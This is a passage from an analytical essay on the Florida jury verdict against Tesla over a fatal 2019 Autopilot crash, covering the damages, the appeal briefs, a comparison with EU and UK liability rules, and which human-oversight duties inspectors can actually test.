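A Florida jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in a Model S in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

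Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025) reported that Tesla argued the driver, McGee, was entirely at fault. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive. On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee.

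| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Victims' losses, as valued by the jury | About $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% share of those losses | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total against Tesla | About $243 million |

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 and found that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the case was still pending in August 2026.

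Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. In one of these briefs, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. If the court agrees, a carmaker could defend weak driver monitoring by showing that its competitors' monitoring is just as weak. But a carmaker cannot easily predict which optional feature a jury will later consider essential.

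Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla has no legal basis because the jury found the driver mainly responsible and Tesla did nothing reprehensible. The jury's finding is a weak reason by itself, because a driver can be mainly responsible for one crash while a company's design decision exposes thousands of other people to the same risk. Whether Tesla's conduct was reprehensible enough to punish is a separate question that may decide the appeal.

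Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A cap based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages would limit punitive damages to about $128 million and reduce the total to about $170 million. If the cap were based on the full compensatory damages, it would be $387 million and would not reduce the award.

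The verdict only partly fits Elish's account. The jury put most of the blame on the driver for failing at a task that people are known to do badly, but this did not protect the company from liability. A jury can consider the design of the human role as well as the human's mistake. This jury did so more than six years after the crash, however, and an appeals court may reverse the result. The percentages are one jury's judgement and can't serve as a general rule for dividing fault.

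The UK's immunity would not have helped McGee, because Autopilot needed supervision. The revised EU directive would have divided the cost differently. If a court found the car defective, the victims could claim all of their losses from Tesla, so their compensation would not depend on McGee's ability to pay. Tesla would then have to pursue McGee for his share. EU law would not require the $200 million in punitive damages.

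### Which duties can be tested?

Duties about what a machine does are easier to test than duties about what a person knows or notices, which an organisation can often meet on paper by appointing someone.

| Duty | What an inspector can test | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Stop control (EU) | Whether the system halts safely | Whether anyone will realise it needs stopping |
| Driver monitoring and takeover requests (UN) | Whether the car reacts when a test driver looks away or does not respond | Whether it detects a driver who is daydreaming |
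| Safety of a careful and competent driver (UK) | Behaviour in test scenarios, crash records | The rate of rare fatal crashes, until the cars have driven very far |
| Logs and suspension of unsafe systems (EU) | Whether logs exist, and what the deployer did after a warning | Errors that nobody recorded |
| Competence and authority (EU) | Performance on seeded errors, and how managers treat overrides | Vigilance on an ordinary day |
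| Awareness of automation bias (EU) | Attendance at training | Whether awareness changes decisions |
| Ability to review a recommendation (US) | Whether the software shows its basis | Whether clinicians review it, and whether that helps |

An inspector who accepts a training certificate and a name on an organisation chart has confirmed only that a person is present. The EU's rules on competence and on detecting malfunctions could support a stricter test that seeds errors deliberately and counts how many the overseer catches, because someone who misses nearly all of them is hardly detecting malfunctions. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 explicitly requires deployers to run such a test or sets a pass mark. The Commission could ask deployers in its guidelines to report the share of seeded errors their staff catch, the share of correct outputs they wrongly override, and the number of cases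 behind each figure. A single pass mark for all systems would make less sense, since missing a heart attack is much worse than wrongly refusing a small loan.
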